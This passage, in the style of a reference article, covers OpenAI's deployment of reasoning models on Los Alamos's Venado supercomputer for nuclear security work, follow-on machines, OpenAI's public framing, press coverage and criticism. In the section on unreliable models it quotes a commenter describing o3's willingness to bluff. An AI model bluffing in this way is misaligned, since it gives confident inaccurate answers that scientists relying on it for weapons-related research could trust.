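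OpenAI has not explained how these rules apply to Venado. It may regard stockpile stewardship as maintenance, which the ban on development would not cover. That argument would work for studying plutonium aging but less well for developing a new high explosive, which would probably need an exception. The unpublished agreement could also contain its own rules on weapons work.

### New machines and later agreements

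In its first year, Venado supported research on materials, disease treatment and the power grid. According to Vox, Venado's move cut off a number of other scientists' projects, and this was a major reason for building two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. The article does not name the projects.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reserved Mission for classified work, where it will replace the older Crossroads machine, and made Vision available for unclassified science. The laboratory expected both to be running in 2027, provided the government funded them. Vox later reported that they would arrive in summer 2026, but NNSA (2026) put full deployment in 2027 and 2028, so scientists who lost access to Venado in 2025 may wait two years or more for Vision. The first part of Mission, Starlight, is due in late 2026, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful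 technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). A third machine, Veritas, will serve research the laboratory funds internally.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, each of the new Nvidia graphics processors in Mission and Vision should deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one in Venado. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI has announced that OpenAI's models will run on either machine. Nvidia reported that URSA, a Los Alamos AI agent that can plan experiments and run simulations, works on Venado and will also run on the new machines, but did not identify which model the agent uses.

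OpenAI's December 2025 memorandum with the Energy Department left specific projects to later agreements and listed fusion energy as a possible subject. When it announced the memorandum, OpenAI described the work on Venado as support for "complex scientific and national research challenges" and did not repeat the nuclear clause or its conditions.

In July 2026 OpenAI offered researchers in the Genesis Mission up to $10 million worth of access to its models for $2.5 million. It also promised some laboratory researchers the use of GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, and gave trusted laboratory leaders early access to selected models. It did not connect any of these offers with Venado or nuclear weapons.

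OpenAI wrote in both statements that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, but did not name them. The latest model any source identifies on Venado is o3. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has taken one to Los Alamos.

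## How OpenAI presented the agreement and how others received it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Venado agreement at a company event in Washington on 30 January 2025. In their published remarks, Altman and other OpenAI leaders have mostly discussed it in terms of science and competition with China. The company addresses nuclear weapons most clearly in the unsigned announcement on its website. Many news outlets, by contrast, put the nuclear work in their headlines.

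### The Washington event

OpenAI called the event "Building to Win: AI Economics" and held it in a rented office near Capitol Hill. The guests included Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Republican Senator Mike Rounds and White House technology adviser Lynne Parker, according to *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025), a Politico newsletter article. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, was due to demonstrate unreleased features off the record. Axios reported that OpenAI had never before shown US officials new technology ahead of its release.

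Nine days earlier, Altman had joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in data centers. In the week of the event, OpenAI also released ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot for government agencies. US technology shares fell sharply that week as investors grew alarmed about a powerful model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained at a fraction of the usual cost. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

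OpenAI had planned the event earlier, though it may have looked like a response to DeepSeek. *AI in America* (2025), an OpenAI policy paper dated 13 January, promised a gathering in Washington on 30 January about AI and economic growth.

When guests asked about DeepSeek, Altman insisted that staying ahead still required expensive computing. Nobody challenged this at the time. Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, later called the event a "dog-and-pony show" and the technology "wholly unimpressive". Gregory Allen of CSIS thought OpenAI would find "open ears in Washington" if it could show that it contributed to American leadership in AI. An agreement with the national laboratories was a convenient example of such a contribution.

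### What Altman and Lehane said

The Politico article quotes Altman only briefly, on "serious competition" from DeepSeek and the need for "democratic values" to win the AI race. News reports of the event do not quote him on the agreement itself.

Altman spoke more directly about the laboratories on 8 May 2025, the same month OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he told the Senate Commerce Committee that scientists at national laboratories were using OpenAI's reasoning models to "accelerate breakthroughs in areas like energy". He named five laboratories, including Los Alamos but not Livermore or Sandia. The written testimony does not mention Venado or nuclear weapons.

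At the hearing, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked how such partnerships supported scientific research. Altman replied that scientists used models like o3 to review literature, propose experiments and analyze data, according to a transcript on Dailymotion. He said laboratory scientists had found earlier models "kind of cool" but called the new ones a "legitimate game changer". He gave no examples. Neither man mentioned weapons, but the question was about research.

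NPR interviewed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, on the day of the announcement. In the transcript, published by Finger Lakes Public Radio as *OpenAI touts new government partnership and support for A.I. infrastructure* (2025), the host mentioned nuclear security in her introduction and asked when the partnership might produce results. Lehane said it would "support national security imperatives" but gave no date. Most of the interview was about Stargate and DeepSeek, and Lehane repeatedly described a race with China between "democratic, free AI" and authoritarian AI.

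### OpenAI's arguments

OpenAI gave four reasons for the agreement in its written announcement. The first was its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities across many fields) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI called the US government a "critical partner" in that mission but did not explain why. Los Alamos suggested a practical reason in its own announcement, saying that its research facilities produce scientific data unavailable anywhere else. However, the government may need OpenAI more than OpenAI needs the government. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

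OpenAI also presented support for nuclear security as a duty. It called the work "highly consequential" and its own help "critical" to its commitment to national security. But high stakes are a reason to stay away unless the model is good enough to help. OpenAI presumably meant the promised review of uses and the advice from cleared researchers to address this problem.

OpenAI also wrote that AI is changing world politics and that the partnership would let the company "help guide that transformation". People often give this kind of influence as a reason to work inside an institution instead of criticizing it from outside. The argument depends on the institution listening, and OpenAI has not given an example of anything the laboratories did differently on its advice. In August 2026 OpenAI said it has no oversight role over the government, which weakens the argument further, although an adviser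 can have influence without oversight.

Finally, OpenAI expected the partnership to lead to more safety testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is probably the strongest of the four arguments, because the laboratories have expertise that AI companies lack. Los Alamos National Laboratory had made a similar argument in 2024, citing the Energy Department's "unique data" and workforce. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called that year's biology study "a natural progression in our mission". But the study did not need a model on Venado. A copy of the model on a classified network could help with tests too secret for a commercial service, though neither party gave this as a reason.

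In 2026, OpenAI also used the project to argue for more government spending on computers. Lehane (2026) urged congressional leaders to secure a supply of chips and data centers before agencies needed them, and compared such a supply to the country's oil reserve. He wrote that Los Alamos had been able to run o3 securely because it already had Venado, but called this "the exception". The example supports his point, although OpenAI would also benefit if the government had more machines that could run its models.

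### The Manhattan Project comparison

On 28 February 2025, OpenAI and nine national laboratories held the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", a day of experiments with AI models. According to OpenAI, participants entered more than 20,000 prompts, on subjects from weather prediction to nuclear forensics (tracing nuclear material to its source). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, joined Energy Secretary Chris Wright at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which took part in the Manhattan Project.

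"We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Wright said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). In OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), he called the original project "a patriotic effort that changed the world" and AI "a race that the United States must win". He did not mention the bomb in either statement. Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee congressman who also attended, wanted the country to win "the AI Arms Race".

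Brockman did not use the comparison in his own statement. He called scientific research "one of the most promising applications of AI", thanked Wright for his commitment to American leadership, and hoped that AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective" in the coming years. OpenAI's page about the event includes a summary of the January agreement that omits the nuclear work. It describes the agreement's purpose as breakthroughs in "materials science, renewable energy, astrophysics, and more", nearly the same list OpenAI had used in January to explain what Venado was designed for.

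Weil took a similar approach when he visited Los Alamos for the launch of o3 on Venado in August 2025. He said work that once took years could take months, and that OpenAI wanted to unlock "discoveries that improve lives". Government officials were more direct about the purpose. In the same Los Alamos announcement, Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, said the partnership would help the weapons laboratories with "our most pressing national security problems".

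### Press coverage

Axios covered the agreement as a story about science and politics, emphasizing OpenAI's efforts to work with the new administration. It did not mention the nuclear work. The Albuquerque Journal used the laboratory's phrase, "national security research". Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership* quoted OpenAI's full paragraph on nuclear security without comment.

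Other outlets gave the nuclear work more prominence. CNBC put "nuclear weapons security" in the headline of its report. Kowatek's *OpenAI will offer its tech to US national labs*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, has a headline that ends "for nuclear weapons research". The tone was more startled in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* and Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, which had the subheading "Wait, what?"

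Futurism published the most alarmed report, Tangermann's *OpenAI Strikes Deal With US Government to Use Its AI*. It opens with the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a military computer starts a nuclear war. IFLScience's *OpenAI And Los Alamos Lab Will Use AI For Nuclear Weapon Security* also begins with a *Terminator* reference, but then assures readers that ChatGPT would not make decisions on nuclear strategy.

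Some of these reports went further than OpenAI's announcement:

| Report | Claim | OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC | The models will be used for "nuclear weapons security" | A fair summary of "securing nuclear materials and weapons" |
| TechCrunch, copied by Kowatek | The technology is for "nuclear weapons research" | Describes nuclear security, not weapons research |
| Gizmodo | The partnership is "focused on reducing the risk of nuclear war" | Uses these words for the laboratories' nuclear security program |
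| Engadget | OpenAI's cleared researchers will review the uses | Does not make clear who carries out the review |
| Tangermann | The government is handing AI some "control over nuclear weapons" | Nothing about control |

Tangermann also cited CNBC when he attributed a sentence from the company's announcement to Altman, but CNBC had attributed it to OpenAI. The TechCrunch headline did not summarize the announcement accurately, but it came closer to describing Venado's later use in weapons research.

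### Public comments and missing voices

Readers' comments were often hostile. Slashdot's *OpenAI Teases 'New Era' of AI In US, Deepens Ties With Government* drew 25 comments. One person doubted that a model that loses track within five sentences could predict threats. Another thought the project was a way to extract money, since DeepSeek's model ran well on a home computer. Several expected a large bill for taxpayers, although nobody had published a price. These comments came from a few people who chose to post, so they cannot show what the public thought.

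Few specialists seem to have commented. One AI safety researcher, van der Weij, discussed Vox's 2026 report in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Van der Weij was unsure what to conclude from the report but thought more people should know about it, and noted that some laboratory staff seemed unconcerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

No named arms-control expert, New Mexico watchdog group, or OpenAI employee speaking independently of the company is known to have commented publicly on the agreement. Local groups had other priorities. Los Alamos Study Group's *LASG letters 2025* (2025), for example, promoted a campaign against nuclear weapons production. Vox reported that critics of a planned expansion at Los Alamos, which includes another supercomputing complex, objected to its use of electricity and water. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon caused a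 far larger dispute.

### Unreliable models and weapons work

The most common objection was that AI models make things up. Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*, by a journalist who covers AI and nuclear weapons, asked whether the systems the United States plans to use are as prone to this as ChatGPT. Someone replying to van der Weij complained of o3's "catastrophic willingness to bluff about almost anything" and hoped that the laboratories used it only for tasks whose results they could check.

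Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, told Vox, "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all," referring to the computer in the *Terminator* films. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said he had no estimate of the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe and could not recall discussing it with colleagues. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called the technology "just more math".

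Webster's answer is reasonable, since there is no sign that o3 controls any weapon, but it does not address the risk of a scientist trusting a wrong answer. A better reply is that weapons scientists can test the model's suggestions with simulations and experiments. In the 2024 study, for example, a researcher exposed a false claim by running o1-preview's code. Subtle errors in physics are harder to catch, especially if people depend on the model as much as Grider suggested. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since reported increased use of AI models on Venado, but that is not evidence that the models are accurate.

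### Closeness to the Trump administration

Several outlets suspected OpenAI wanted to please President Trump. Engadget wrote that the agreement was "apparently intended to curry favor", and CNBC listed it among moves that seemed aimed at "appeasing" Trump. Altman had given $1 million to the inauguration and written that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him". The Japan Times (2025) reported that Altman called Trump before the inauguration and told him the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence during his presidency. Altman repeated this prediction in his Senate testimony in May.

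OpenAI's relationship with the laboratories began under President Biden. Los Alamos connected the 2024 biology study to Biden's executive order on AI safety, and its researchers visited OpenAI before the November election. A different president might well have approved the same project. Still, the timing of the announcement and the officials on its guest list suggest that OpenAI wanted political credit, since it could have announced the agreement without them. No one has published a record of when the negotiations began, so it is impossible to tell how much the election influenced them.

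### Helping a nuclear weapons program

TechCrunch called the nuclear work controversial and Engadget called it "perhaps" controversial, but neither report named anyone who objected. An obvious objection is that OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, while a nuclear arsenal protects one country and its allies by threatening enormous destruction elsewhere.

In response, researchers at Los Alamos told Vox that as long as the country has nuclear weapons, people should want them to work. Lang, for example, hopes for explosives that do not react when dropped, and even an opponent of nuclear weapons might prefer a safer one. OpenAI responded that the work would reduce the risk of nuclear war.

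How convincing these replies are depends on one's view of nuclear deterrence. People who think it prevents wars can see maintaining warheads as a benefit to humanity, while those who want to abolish the weapons may think better maintenance only prolongs the danger. Making components cheaper is also harder to defend on safety grounds than making them less likely to explode by accident. Angry Planet suggested having AI monitor missile silos or uranium enrichment plants under a treaty, which might appeal to both sides, but nobody has said that OpenAI's model does this.

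### Secrecy

In the LessWrong discussion, one person expected most of the important information to be classified and thought readers should ask why officials had chosen to release the rest. The laboratory's obvious defense is that details of weapons work could help other countries build or defeat nuclear weapons. It has also been fairly open in some ways, publishing its 2024 tests of o1-preview, including the failures, and allowing a Vox reporter to visit in January 2026. But the need to protect weapons data does not explain why the parties have not released the price of the agreement or a general account of how they review uses.

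### The arms-race view

Some people at Los Alamos were less comfortable with talk of a race than Wright or Lehane. Pruet, then head of the National Security AI Office, told Dickman in March 2025 that AI was increasingly likely to give nations strategic and perhaps decisive advantages. But he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with seeing this as a traditional arms race. He cited warnings of enormous risks to humanity and reports that China's leaders had become more concerned about them. He thought the only way to manage the risks might be "new kinds of international collaborations and agreements".

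Pruet also worried about leaving science to private companies. After the Second World War, the government paid for large research machines that universities could not afford, and he wanted it to do the same for AI. He warned that relying on companies to build the machines could lead to "a very different country".

Lang, who later led the same office, also thought it was a mistake to describe AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race. He preferred to remember the Manhattan Project as a group of scientists from many fields working toward one goal. Van der Weij found this odd because the project had begun as a race.
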